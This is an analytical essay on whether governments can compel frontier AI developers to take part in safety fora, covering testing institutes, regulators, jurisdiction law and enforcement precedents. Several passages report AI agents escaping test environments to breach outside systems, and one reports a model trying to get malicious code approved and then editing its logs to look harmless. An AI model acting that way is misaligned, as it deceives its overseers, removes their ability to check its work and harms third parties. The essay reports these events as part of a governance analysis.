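# Can AI developers be compelled to take part in safety fora? Jurisdiction, leverage and the historical record

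## What would it mean to compel an AI developer to take part?

A handful of companies, called frontier developers, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. These models run chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, write text and computer code, and can now carry out long tasks with little supervision. Most of these companies are American, and most of the others are Chinese. They rely on compute providers, which supply the chips, data centres and cloud services used to train and run models. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written with advice from nominees of more than 30 countries and international organisations, found that at least 700 million people were using the leading systems every week by early 2026. It also found that most efforts to manage the risks were still voluntary, though a few jurisdictions had started to make some practices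 legal duties.

Governments, parliaments and international organisations have set up bodies where they expect AI companies to explain themselves. A safety forum is any such body, permanent or occasional, in which people examine AI risks or discuss rules for them. Companies often take part willingly. Their participation is compelled only when they take part because refusal would bring a legal or material penalty. Whether a state can impose such a penalty depends a good deal on where the developer's managers, machines and customers are, and these may all be in different countries.

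Demand for compulsion grew after July 2026, when a combination of OpenAI models being tested for their ability to attack computer systems escaped the closed test environment and broke into the live infrastructure of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. The attack involved some 700 AI agents, programs that use a model to act on their own over many steps. Anthropic then checked its own tests and found that its models had compromised three outside organisations, which it attributed to a misunderstanding with its evaluation partner (Mondaq, *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?*, 2026). Members of a US Senate subcommittee sent letters (Law360, *OpenAI Faces Senate Probe Into Hugging Face Breach*), and California's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI (CBS News, *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*, 2026).

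### Five kinds of forum

A parliamentary inquiry takes testimony, mostly in public, and usually ends in a report. On 13 October 2026 the UK House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee questioned OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, along with four former employees and several senior officials, according to Infobae's *OpenAI y Anthropic le pidieron al Parlamento británico que los regule* (2026).

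A regulator supervises compliance with existing law. The European Union's AI Office does this for general-purpose models under the AI Act, the EU's main AI law. It sent its first requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its enforcement powers began. The date comes from *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers in the EU.

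National testing institutes examine the models themselves. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has about 100 employees and £360 million of public money. Its testers try to get models to produce instructions for weapons or hacking, then tell the developer what worked. The United States has a smaller counterpart, and Australia, Canada, China, France, India, Japan and Singapore have formed similar bodies, according to The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*.

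Summits bring ministers and company executives together for a few days. The series began at Bletchley Park in England in 2023 and moved on to Seoul, Paris and India. The agenda can drift from one host to the next. Chesterman (2026) notes in *Architecture Without an Architect* that many who attended the Paris meeting thought it closer to a trade show than to a discussion of risk. The British government wants to use its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI, as 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* sets out. The United Nations has an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose experts assess research but cannot order a company to do anything.

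### Six levels of participation

Taking part can mean anything from sending a lobbyist to switching off a model. The burden on the company rises roughly in this order:

1. Attending. The company sends somebody, and it usually chooses whom. OpenAI and Anthropic sent their heads of policy for Europe, the Middle East and Africa to the October hearing, as LBC's *OpenAI ‘not racing to the bottom’ on AI safety, MPs told* records, and not their chief executives.
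2. Answering questions, in person or in writing, on subjects that the forum picks.
3. Handing over documents, such as test results, incident logs and internal messages. In October the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection and competition agency, demanded documents from OpenAI and Anthropic by subpoena, a legal order to testify or produce records, as Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, reported.
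4. Giving access to models, so that outsiders can run their own tests, preferably before release.
5. Admitting inspectors, who go into offices, data centres or internal computer systems and look at training runs, records and machines for themselves.
6. Obeying the forum's decisions: delaying a release, stopping a training run, withdrawing a model already on sale.

A power to compel one of these does not include a power to compel the next. At the October hearing, MPs questioned four companies. Henry de Zoete, the director of AISI, then told them that his institute could not stop a company from releasing a model it considered dangerous. Cat Little, the most senior official in the Cabinet Office, agreed that the whole regime was voluntary for now. The committee could get companies to attend but had no way to get access to their models. Its later report listed the lack of statutory powers to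 access models among ten weaknesses in British safeguards. According to Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*, the committee proposed a new regulator, separate from AISI, with legal power to require independent verification of safety claims, pause high-risk training and prohibit deployment.

The power to impose severe penalties on a developer does not guarantee the lesser power to examine its models. The EU can threaten a developer with heavy fines or a ban, yet it took months to test Mythos, an Anthropic model with strong hacking abilities, after US export control orders, according to The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* The EU can legally ban a product it has never examined, but that option is not very attractive.

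A forum may want more than truthful answers, partly because the company may not know the answers. Henna Virkkunen, the European commissioner responsible for technology, said that developers are sometimes unaware of what their own agents are doing and that the Commission had learned of some incidents from the press, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). An OpenAI agent breached Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, in June 2026. OpenAI says it found out only in August, according to MyJoyOnline's *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs called to appear at Australian AI probe*, which covers a Senate inquiry's written requests to the two chief executives. If so, an OpenAI witness under oath in July could honestly have denied the breach. To find out what the company itself doesn't know, somebody has to read the logs or test the model.

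An order to the developer alone may leave copies of a model running on other firms' machines, even if the developer obeys. TVN24's *Deklaracja OpenAI i Anthropic w sprawie niebezpiecznych modeli AI* reports that Tom Duff Gordon of OpenAI told British MPs the company could halt the training or deployment of a model it controlled, but that it does not always control models that other firms host.

The upper levels also seem weakly developed in many countries besides Britain. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026), in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, assessed public information on 24 countries and found most fairly well prepared in institutions and organisation but weaker in technical evaluation, verification and accountability. Fewer than 30% had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses. The sample is not presented as representative of the world, and a published arrangement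 may work badly in practice, but the weaknesses are where the British evidence suggests they would be.

### Compulsion, inducement and pressure

The simplest test of compulsion is what happens to a company that refuses. In 2025 two Commons committees invited Google and OpenAI to a session on AI and copyright, and both companies declined. One of the committee chairs then wrote to them with four questions and a deadline about three weeks away, according to Screen Daily's *Google and OpenAI urged to respond to UK government consultation on AI*. By that test, the committees' request was an invitation, whatever its tone. Press reports are a poor guide to whether attendance is compulsory. LBC's *Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to face MPs amid AI safety concerns* used both "summoned" and "invited" for the October 2026 hearing, although the committee had asked the firms to confirm whether they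 would send anyone.

Whether an AI developer must answer questions from members of Congress can depend on whether their party holds the majority. In August 2026 House Democrats, then in the minority, sent OpenAI 23 questions and a deadline. Stanciuc (2026) pointed out in *Congress sends OpenAI 23 questions and a 24 August deadline* that putting executives under oath depended on the Republican Speaker. From 3 January 2027, after the midterm elections, Democrats will run the committees that can compel testimony or internal documents under threat of prosecution, according to Arab News' *Silicon Valley faces Democratic reckoning after betting on Trump*.

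Reputational pressure works through embarrassment. Liam Byrne, who chairs the British committee, said he wanted the October session to expose the differences between the companies. At the session, OpenAI and Anthropic asked for binding rules, while Google DeepMind and Meta declined to back them and incurred no penalty for it. An inducement gives the company something in return for taking part. For example, AISI's testers got past the safeguards on OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours, and a developer that receives such a finding can fix the fault before a criminal finds it.

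Conditional access means making entry to a market, or the supply of chips, finance or services, depend on taking part. It can be compulsion or inducement. Threatening to shut a developer out of a market where it already sells is compulsion, because the developer faces a material penalty. If a state instead offers a new public contract to developers that open their models to testing, that is an inducement. But the baseline for telling a penalty from a benefit is open to argument. If every rival has already won such a contract, the offer starts to look like one the developer cannot refuse.

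Outsiders also cannot always tell why someone took part. On 3 December 2026, the US Senate Banking Committee questioned Jensen Huang, the head of the chip designer Nvidia. The senators also approved a subpoena for the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, to take effect only if he failed to appear as scheduled two weeks later, according to WSOC-TV's *Takeaways from a combative Senate hearing for Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang*. If he appears as scheduled, his attendance will formally be voluntary, even though the committee had already approved a subpoena. The EU's first requests to developers were similarly ambiguous. They were titled "Simple request for information", but The New Indian Express describes such requests as a preliminary step that can lead to an investigation. The companies answered, but their answers alone do not show how much the prospect of fines influenced them.

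### Jurisdiction, and who holds what

Lawyers divide a state's authority over people and companies into three parts.

Prescriptive jurisdiction is a state's authority to make rules that apply to particular people and conduct. The EU exercises it through the AI Act, which puts duties on every company that places a general-purpose model on the European market, including companies with no office there.

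Adjudicative jurisdiction is the authority of a state's courts to hear a case against a party. For example, a French court could rule against a Californian company only if it found a sufficient connection between France and either the company or the dispute.

Enforcement jurisdiction is a state's authority to carry out its rules by force, seizure, arrest or search. It mostly stops at the border, because one state's police and bailiffs may not act in another state without its permission.

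International law sets different limits on a state's power to make laws, decide cases and enforce the results. In practice, a state can have a valid law, and even a judgment, that it has no way to enforce.

Which parts a state can use depends on what the developer keeps in its territory. The home state is where the developer has its legal seat or its headquarters and leading staff. For OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google that is the United States, and for DeepSeek and Alibaba it is China. Google DeepMind is harder to place because its head office is in London but its parent company is in California. Britain therefore has authority over many of the researchers but not over the board that makes the final decisions.

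The host state is where the developer's data centres are located. OpenAI's best-known site is in Abilene, Texas, and in 2025 it announced plans for another in Abu Dhabi, which would make the United Arab Emirates a host state even though OpenAI has no frontier lab there. Most countries are market states, which have users or customers but neither headquarters nor major data centres. A further group of countries is involved in making the chips. Nvidia designs its processors in California, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures them, largely in Taiwan, using machines from ASML in the Netherlands.

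Chesterman argues that states keep formidable powers over markets, infrastructure, strategic inputs and the firms themselves. Market states hold the power over markets, host states over infrastructure, supplier states over inputs and home states over firms, and the United States has a large share of all four. He also stresses that a few private companies decide what to build, how fast, with what safeguards and when to release it. A state can punish or forbid such decisions, but it often learns of them late.

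A state can at least address every developer that sells in its market. The EU sent its safety questions to about ten companies with the most advanced models, including American and Chinese firms, according to TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją. "Istnieje ryzyko*. Access to models is less secure, because a developer's home state can forbid access that the developer would have granted. In April 2026 AISI was the only government body outside the United States with access to Mythos for safety testing. By September Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the United States had its successor, Mythos 5.1, and reports followed that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers. A minister later confirmed that AISI was testing the latest generation, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, according to The Indian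 Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. He added that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be realistic about how permanent any such outcome was.

### A developer in four states

These powers overlap too much in real companies to show separately, so a hypothetical company is useful here. Its headquarters, directors and researchers are in state A. It trains and runs its models in data centres in state B, on machines owned by a cloud supplier from state C. Its customers are in state D.

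Suppose that during a test one of the developer's agents breaks into the computers of a hospital in D. D's parliament wants the chief executive to testify, its regulator wants the logs and its testing institute wants the model. D can pass a law that covers the developer, and its courts may well agree to hear the hospital's claim. But its officers cannot search an office in A or a server hall in B. On its own territory, D can block the product or seize any money and property the developer keeps there.

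A can do nearly everything D wants. It can summon the directors, subpoena the documents, search the offices and order a training run to stop. But A may see no reason to act, since the hospital is not in A, and it may forbid the developer to show the model to foreigners. B can send inspectors into the building and cut the power, but the inspectors will learn little about the model without the developer's help, and the developer can keep a copy elsewhere. C can order its cloud company to suspend the service or to report who is renting how many chips. Suspension would disrupt the developer's work within hours, at least until it found another supplier. If D wants the logs or the model, it has to persuade A, B or C to act, or make the developer's sales in D depend on handing them over.

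## What do developers do when taking part is voluntary?

State D's regulator could start by asking for the logs. Developers agree to many such requests, including some intrusive ones, so the case for compulsion depends on what regulators cannot get by asking.

### What the companies have promised

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each promised to publish a framework setting out the level of risk it would treat as intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below that level. The companies set their own limits and could decide how far, if at all, governments would help to assess the risks, so none had promised to accept an outside assessment.

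Testing agreements involve much more access. AISI tests models before and after release, by agreement with the developers, and had tested more than 30 by October 2025, according to a minister's written answer in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). That month, OpenAI and Anthropic described similar work with both AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Whittaker notes in *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security* that the British government had already referred to developers giving "deep system access".

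The US government added a review procedure in August 2026, after an order from President Trump in June. Developers may submit closed models, whose inner workings they keep private, for review before release. Open models, which anyone can download, are exempt. Trump's order called for a classified framework, so outsiders do not know how officials decide whether a model is dangerous, according to Gizmodo's *While AI Keeps Going Rogue, Trump’s Safety Theater Makes No Sense*.

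In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed giving third-party evaluators permanent access to the leading companies so they could verify safety measures. The proposal was part of a wider call to slow development, which the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind endorsed. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta replied that companies already had strong incentives to move at a safe pace, according to Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026). Anthropic committed to giving evaluators this access without waiting for its rivals, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, the news agency ANI reported that month.

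An evaluator who works inside the company is close to being an inspector, but much depends on who chooses and pays the evaluator, and on whether they are allowed to share their findings outside the company. *AI oversight*, an opinion piece in Mint, proposed AISI for the role because it has no commercial stake in the findings.

Then, on 29 September, Trump and the heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new name for AI. The accord is a single page long, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Each company promises four layers of control:

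- technical controls that monitor its models during training and use, especially for hacking and for biological and chemical threats;
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator;
- an independent committee of the board, which receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes the faults.

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that Trump called the accord "morally binding" but that it created no new legal requirement. The companies have no common auditor or single testing method and will meet to work out standards among themselves, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. The text, quoted at length in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, leaves open whether "to codify these steps into laws or regulations"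 later. None of the accord's four layers includes a promise to show the government a model or an audit report.

### What they have delivered

Developers' early record was poor. In 2024 a Commons committee found that AISI, then less than a year old, could not get some developers' models for testing before release, although the companies had agreed to this at Bletchley. Rowe's *MPs on AI* reports that the MPs wanted the next government to name any that had refused. Shortly before the Seoul summit, the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, had argued that the voluntary approach was failing to give proper assurance, and it proposed statutory powers in *Safety first?*.

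Access has improved a lot since then. In August 2026 Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, said that Britain was the only country outside the United States with access to almost every frontier model from the major Western companies, according to IBTimes UK's *Britain Signals AI Regulation Could Follow*. He was defending his own government's policy, but the testing has produced findings that were probably unwelcome to the companies. That month AISI reported that new OpenAI and Anthropic models had acted against real people and organisations on the live internet during tests that were meant to be controlled. Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to get a human developer to approve malicious code for a live software project. When the developer grew suspicious, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless.

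This record probably overstates how much companies would cooperate if nobody could ever compel them. Narayan told Parliament on 8 July that legislation could eventually form part of the government's approach, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents*, and he repeated the warning in August. A company that expects legislation if it refuses to take part has a reason to cooperate that it would not have without that threat.

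The most recent comparison of companies is *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), published in July by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for tighter control of AI. Its reviewers gave failing grades to xAI, DeepSeek of China and Mistral of France, which came last. Since the previous edition, Meta had risen from sixth to fourth and xAI had fallen from fourth to seventh. OpenAI led on risk assessment, partly because it worked with a wide range of outside testers.

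The index grades safety practice in general, so a company could keep every promise it made at Seoul and still do badly. Even so, xAI and Mistral had both signed at Seoul, and signing evidently did not raise their practice to a standard the reviewers would pass. Mistral's result is weak evidence that binding law doesn't help either. The EU has the strictest rules, but its enforcement powers over these models began only in August, after the index came out.

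### What MPs heard in October

The officials who appeared before the Commons committee on 13 October described a testing body that relies entirely on companies handing over their models. According to Infobae, Henry de Zoete admitted that he could not stop a release and said that AISI does not certify models and "does not say yes or no" to any of them. ITPro's *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law* reported that Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights had made the same complaint in September. Liam Byrne said after the October hearing that officials had admitted the government still had not decided how or when to act, according to the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026).

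Lord Booth-Smith of Anthropic told MPs that the company would withdraw a model if AISI or one of the intelligence agencies gave it convincing evidence that the model was dangerous, TVN24 reported. Tom Duff Gordon of OpenAI told them that his company had cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because "it didn't refuse enough", according to LBC. Cancelling a flagship product is expensive, and this is probably the best single piece of evidence that a developer can restrain itself without an order. But OpenAI made that safety judgement itself, as Anthropic would when deciding whether evidence was convincing. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), the November report of the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, concluded that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee action when the public and company assessments differ.

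The four companies disagreed about whether to change this. Booth-Smith said that rules should be mandatory and that voluntary commitments were not enough. Duff Gordon was more cautious. He wanted some mandatory elements, starting with incident reporting, and an international convention. When asked whether he supported a binding legal framework, Owen Larter of Google DeepMind said that the company's priority was to work on standards. Rob Sherman of Meta was glad that Britain already had regulators for particular sectors. Computer Weekly's *Transnational AI regulation needed to protect human rights in the UK* reported that in February he had called the British approach "really thoughtful and sensible". Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has yet had to obey a mandatory British rule, so their support for such rules is untested.

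### The case for compulsion

The argument runs roughly like this:

1. A developer can stop cooperating whenever it likes.
2. The developers least willing to cooperate are the ones a safety forum most needs to hear from.
3. Competition punishes a developer for being candid.

So a voluntary forum will tend to lose its most important participants, or their most important information, when it needs them most.

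Developers can stop taking part. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all once banned military uses of their models, then gradually reversed those bans between 2024 and 2026. The companies needed nobody's permission to do so, though the bans were not promises to a safety forum. Britain's loss of access to Mythos 5.1 is a less clear case. If the White House asked Anthropic to withhold the model, a British law requiring access might only have left the company with conflicting instructions from two governments.

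Whether the least cooperative developers matter most depends on how capable their models are. An uncooperative firm with weak models may be less dangerous than a helpful firm with very strong ones. The incidents of July 2026 involved OpenAI and Anthropic, which have both given testers unusual access, though they may also be better than others at noticing such incidents or more willing to publish them. The premise is strongest for a developer that is both capable and uncooperative. Such a developer could fall outside Narayan's claim, which covers only Western companies, or the American procedure, which exempts open models. The Commons committee observed that most of the leading developers, American and Chinese, are beyond Britain's jurisdiction, so making participation compulsory in Britain would not by itself bring in DeepSeek.

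Competition can discourage developers from reporting faults. If two rivals discover the same fault and only one reports it and delays its release, that developer gets bad press and loses customers to the other. Each therefore has a reason to say nothing, even if both would prefer that both report. A law that binds both removes much of the disadvantage, which is one reason a company might sincerely ask for rules that it could follow voluntarily but doesn't.

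The evidence is mixed. Former employees told MPs about commercial pressure, restrictive contracts and financial disincentives that can keep staff quiet, according to the Society for Computers & Law. But Google, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI confirmed in September that models had escaped from test environments. Outsiders cannot tell how complete those admissions were. It was Australia's prime minister who announced the Medicare breach, and Axios reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of incidents, according to Fladgate.

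In November 2024, Amodei said that testing had to be mandatory because otherwise nothing would "verify or ensure" that companies were following their own plans, according to the Center for AI Policy's *CAIP Celebrates the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024). Without such testing, outsiders would have to take a company's word that it was following its plan, even if it was doing so perfectly.

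### The case for consent

A company under legal threat answers through its lawyers. It may hand over only what the order names and tell its engineers to stop talking informally with the testers, so the forum could understand less even though it receives more documents. The Tony Blair Institute, a think tank, argues in *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* that turning AISI into a regulator would threaten its standing as a trusted technical body.

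Britain also has special access to American models that it could lose. More than 20 countries, including Germany and Canada, have backed a Finnish call for mandatory testing before release, but Britain had not signed it by late September. The former cabinet minister Darren Jones wanted Britain to sign, but thought it had not done so partly because this access gives the government a reason to stay in step with Washington, according to Nation.Cymru's *Burnham urged to back international call for tougher AI rules*.

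One reply is that a legal duty sets a minimum, and companies can still offer more. Keeping the Commons committee's proposed regulator separate from AISI would also mean that the people asking for frank technical help don't hand out penalties. I think this separation would only partly work. If AISI passes everything it learns to the regulator, engineers will treat the two as one body. If it doesn't, the regulator may have to act without the best evidence.

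Compulsion might also change companies' duties less than this objection implies. The ten mandatory guardrails that Australia proposed in 2024 and abandoned in December 2025 would mostly have added a compliance check to its existing voluntary standard. Nine were identical to that standard, and the tenth was a requirement to have compliance assessed, according to *Three questions to ask before you trust an AI safety claim*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum.

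A second worry is that no order can extract expertise. A subpoena can produce a model or a file, but testers also need to know where to look, and the people who know best often work for the developer. Several British regulators told the human rights committee that their biggest problem was a lack of resources, not powers. Money does seem to buy some independence from developers, though. AISI has an annual budget of about £66 million, compared with $10 million for its American counterpart, and it has hired technical staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, many of whom took a pay cut, according to Mint. A regulator with powers but no such staff would be fairly useless. Ritchie complains in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level* that AISI has the staff but not the powers.

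I think the strongest objection to a mandatory forum is that established firms may shape it to suit themselves. In 2024, a member of the House of Lords warned that big companies might lobby for rules that benefit them at others' expense (Parallel Parliament, *Large Language Models and Generative AI (Communications and Digital Committee Report)*). When Amodei asked for a narrow exemption from competition law so that developers could coordinate on safety, Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, said he was "deeply suspicious" of companies that wanted such exemptions while lobbying for new regulation. He warned that it could look like "moat digging", or building barriers against competitors. A company with billions of dollars can also afford expensive independent testing much more easily (TechRadar, *Nowhere in the world, including the UK*).

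OpenAI says British law should cover only the handful of companies with the most powerful systems and exempt start-ups, according to Vanguardia's *OpenAI insta a los legisladores británicos a controlar la tecnología*. That would spare small firms the cost of complying unless they built comparably powerful systems.

Voluntary participation does not prevent capture, however. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, reported that the White House discussed its unpublished review procedure in August with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other leading companies, and that smaller developers were unhappy about the secrecy. Under the September accord, the companies write the standards. Under the Commons committee's proposal, ministers would decide which risks are acceptable, using technical evidence from AISI. The companies would have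 less direct control over their own limits, but they would still have plenty of influence over the evidence because they hold most of it.

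## How far can a state reach a company with nothing on its territory?

State D, where the developer has only customers, could pass a law covering the developer but could not search its offices. Lawyers usually trace both the power to legislate and the limit on enforcement to the *Lotus* case. On 2 August 1926 the French steamer *Lotus* struck a Turkish ship on the high seas north of Mytilene, in the Aegean, and eight Turkish nationals died. When the *Lotus* reached Constantinople, Turkey arrested and convicted the French officer who had been on watch. France objected that only a ship's own state could try him. The Permanent Court of International Justice, the forerunner of the International Court of Justice, split six to six in September 1927, and its president's casting vote decided the case for Turkey.

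The judgment left states wide freedom to extend their laws and their courts' jurisdiction to people, property and acts abroad, unless a rule of international law forbids it. But it held that a state needs permission to enforce its laws there, and otherwise "may not exercise its power in any form in the territory of another State".

The first half of the ruling has lost support. A 1958 treaty reversed the result for collisions at sea, and most lawyers now expect a state to show a real connection before it regulates people or companies abroad. Hardly anyone disputes the second half.

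### Which connections fit an AI developer

Territory is the strongest connection, and it lets a state regulate an act that begins abroad and ends at home, such as a shot fired across a border. If the developer's agent breaks into the computers of a hospital in D, the act ends in D, so D can apply its computer-crime law even if the developer has never had a customer there.

Nationality lets a state regulate its own citizens and companies wherever they act. This mostly helps A, the home state. But D could also use it on its own citizens who work for the developer in A, because they presumably want to be able to visit D.

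Under the protective principle, states may also act against conduct abroad that threatens their essential functions, such as forging their currency or spying on them. The principle could apply to a model that helps someone attack D's power grid, but using it to demand routine test results would be a stretch. The victims' nationality is an even weaker basis for jurisdiction, and states mostly reserve it for grave crimes such as terrorism.

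The effects doctrine goes further than territorial jurisdiction by letting a state apply its law to conduct that happens entirely abroad but has consequences on its territory. An American appeals court set it out in 1945 in a case about the aluminium company Alcoa. Judge Learned Hand held that US competition law covered an agreement that foreign firms had made abroad if they meant it to affect imports into the United States and it did. Other governments resented this for decades, though several later adopted versions of their own. European data-protection law uses a narrower test, which covers a foreign company if it offers goods or services to people in Europe or monitors their behaviour there.

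Safety testing poses a problem of timing. A model still in training in B has caused no effect comparable to a hospital losing its records, so a state that wants to examine it before release has to regulate a risk. Caputo, Belfield and colleagues (2024), in *International Governance through Domestic Law in the Forthcoming UK Frontier AI Bill*, reported on a meeting of experts that considered this problem. They suggested that a British law should cover any company whose systems might foreseeably do serious harm in Britain. They also warned against asserting too much power abroad, and wanted Britain to rely on foreign regulators' assurances where these were credible and keep direct intervention for emergencies.

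That clause could cover almost any frontier developer, depending on how courts read "foreseeable". It is still probably defensible, because a hacking model can do serious damage in a country where nobody has bought it. So D can usually justify its rule, but enforcing it against a company in A is much harder.

### From the order to the money

D's regulator first has to deliver its demand. Formally delivering a legal document, called service, is an official act, and some states object when a foreign authority does it on their soil, even by post. The Hague Service Convention of 1965 gives each member a central authority that receives foreign papers and passes them on, and China insists on that route. But the convention covers only civil and commercial matters, so a regulator may have no agreed channel and may simply send an email.

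Ofcom, the British communications regulator, emailed its orders to 4chan, an American message board. 4chan objected that the orders had no legal effect in the United States because Ofcom had bypassed the legal-assistance treaty between the two countries, according to *Dear Ofcom, Your Case Is Legally Void* (2026), an article by the law firm Katten. Many laws avoid this dispute by requiring foreign companies to appoint a local representative who can receive papers, but this works only if the company complies.

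D also needs evidence, but its inspectors cannot visit A or B without permission. In a criminal case, D can send a request to A's authorities under a legal-assistance treaty, but this can take many months, and A may require that the conduct be a crime in both countries. Breaking into a hospital's computers is a crime almost everywhere, but hacking offences usually require a person who acted knowingly, and there is no obvious culprit when an agent has broken out of a test.

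If A is the United States, the hospital could also ask a Californian court for the developer's logs under section 1782, a federal statute that lets American courts order people in their districts to testify or produce documents for a foreign tribunal. The court could refuse. In 2004 the US Supreme Court held that the statute could cover documents that the chip maker AMD wanted for its competition complaint to the European Commission, but it left the decision to the lower court, which then refused. A parliamentary inquiry would have more trouble using the statute than a court would, because it may not count as a tribunal.

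D's courts can hear the hospital's claim and give a default judgment if the developer does not appear. If the developer has no property in D, the hospital then has to ask a court in A to recognise the judgment. A judgment that compensates a private victim has a fair chance of being recognised, provided the court in A accepts D's connection with the case and thinks the procedure was fair.

A regulator's fine is much harder to collect abroad. Courts in most countries, including the United States, have long declined to collect another state's penalties and taxes. The 2019 Hague convention on recognising foreign judgments excludes administrative matters. Katten cited this exclusion as a difficulty for Ofcom if it tries to collect fines abroad. D's regulator could therefore impose a fine larger than the hospital's award and collect none of it.

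American courts have a further reason to reject an order that restricts speech, because they generally refuse to enforce foreign judgments that violate the US Constitution. A federal judge made this point in 4chan's case and added that courts need not enforce foreign penal judgments even when they are constitutional. Byrne (2026), in *Ofcom Concedes Defeat in the 4chan Case*, quotes both remarks and treats the matter as closed. Byrne is 4chan's lawyer, and the judge was commenting on a case that Ofcom had not yet brought. But the remarks fit the older law on foreign penalties, so Ofcom would probably lose.

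D can seize whatever the developer does keep there or send through it, such as a bank balance or money that customers owe. The developer's managers may also have to think about where they travel. Katten notes that people who incur criminal liability under the British law risk arrest if they enter the UK.

### Laws that forbid an answer

Sometimes the developer cannot lawfully give D what it wants. A blocking statute forbids people to comply with certain foreign orders, either at all or without their own government's consent.

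Article 36 of China's Data Security Law, in force since September 2021, is the provision most likely to matter here. It bars organisations and individuals in China from giving data stored in China to foreign judicial or law-enforcement bodies without the Chinese authorities' approval. The law defines data as any record of information, which is broad enough to cover test results, incident logs and the files that make up a model. In serious cases the authorities can fine the company up to 5 million yuan (about $700,000) and revoke its licence, and they can also fine the responsible staff.

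Suppose that A is China. If the logs of the hospital attack are on a server in Hangzhou, D's regulator needs Beijing's approval as well as the company's. If they are in B's data centres, the wording of Article 36 does not cover them, though other Chinese laws on secrets or exports might. Whether Article 36 applies also depends on who requests the logs. A regulator that can impose fines looks like a law-enforcement body, but a testing institute with no such powers may not be one, so it might lawfully obtain logs that a regulator could not. The Chinese authorities would make the final decision on that reading.

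Blocking statutes do not bind foreign judges. In 1987 the US Supreme Court held that a French blocking statute did not deprive American courts of the power to order a French company to produce evidence. A company in that position has to break one of the two states' laws, and it will tend to obey the state that can hurt it more. A Chinese developer with its staff in Hangzhou and nothing in D would probably obey China.

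Western governments use the same kind of law. Britain's Protection of Trading Interests Act of 1980, a response to American competition cases, lets ministers forbid British firms to comply with foreign orders. Some American politicians now want protection from Britain. *Ofcom Concedes Defeat in 4chan Case* (Tsai, 2026) links to two bills before Congress, the GRANITE Act and the HOMEFRONT Act. According to Byrne, either would strip foreign "censors" of immunity and let Americans sue them in federal court. Both bills lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes them first. An order to hand over a model's test results may not count as censorship, but a regulator that also restricted what a chatbot could tell its users would be more exposed to a lawsuit.

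### Companies that refused

#### Clearview AI

Clearview is a New York company that collects photographs of faces from the internet and lets police forces search them. European regulators ordered it to stop processing Europeans' data and to pay nearly €100 million in fines, by TRT World's count. These orders required compliance, the highest level of participation.

European regulators had almost no leverage over Clearview AI. The Star's *Clearview AI faces criminal complaint in Austria for suspected privacy violations* (2025) reports that the company had no establishment in the EU and had not paid its fines, according to noyb, an Austrian privacy group. France fined it €20 million and then, in May 2023, fined it again for not paying (Fortune, 2024). The Dutch authority later fined it €30.5 million and issued four enforcement orders (Library of Congress, *Netherlands*, 2024), but immediately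 admitted that it did not expect to see the money (DutchNews, 2024). In October 2025 noyb filed a criminal complaint in Austria, hoping that prosecutors could be more effective than the fines had been.

The CADE Project's *Noyb files criminal complaint against Clearview AI over mass facial-recognition data scraping* reports that Britain is the only place in Europe where Clearview challenged a regulator in court. The British data regulator fined the company £7.5 million in May 2022. A tribunal ruled in 2023 that the regulator had no jurisdiction, a higher tribunal largely reversed that ruling in October 2025, and the Court of Appeal heard the case in October 2026.

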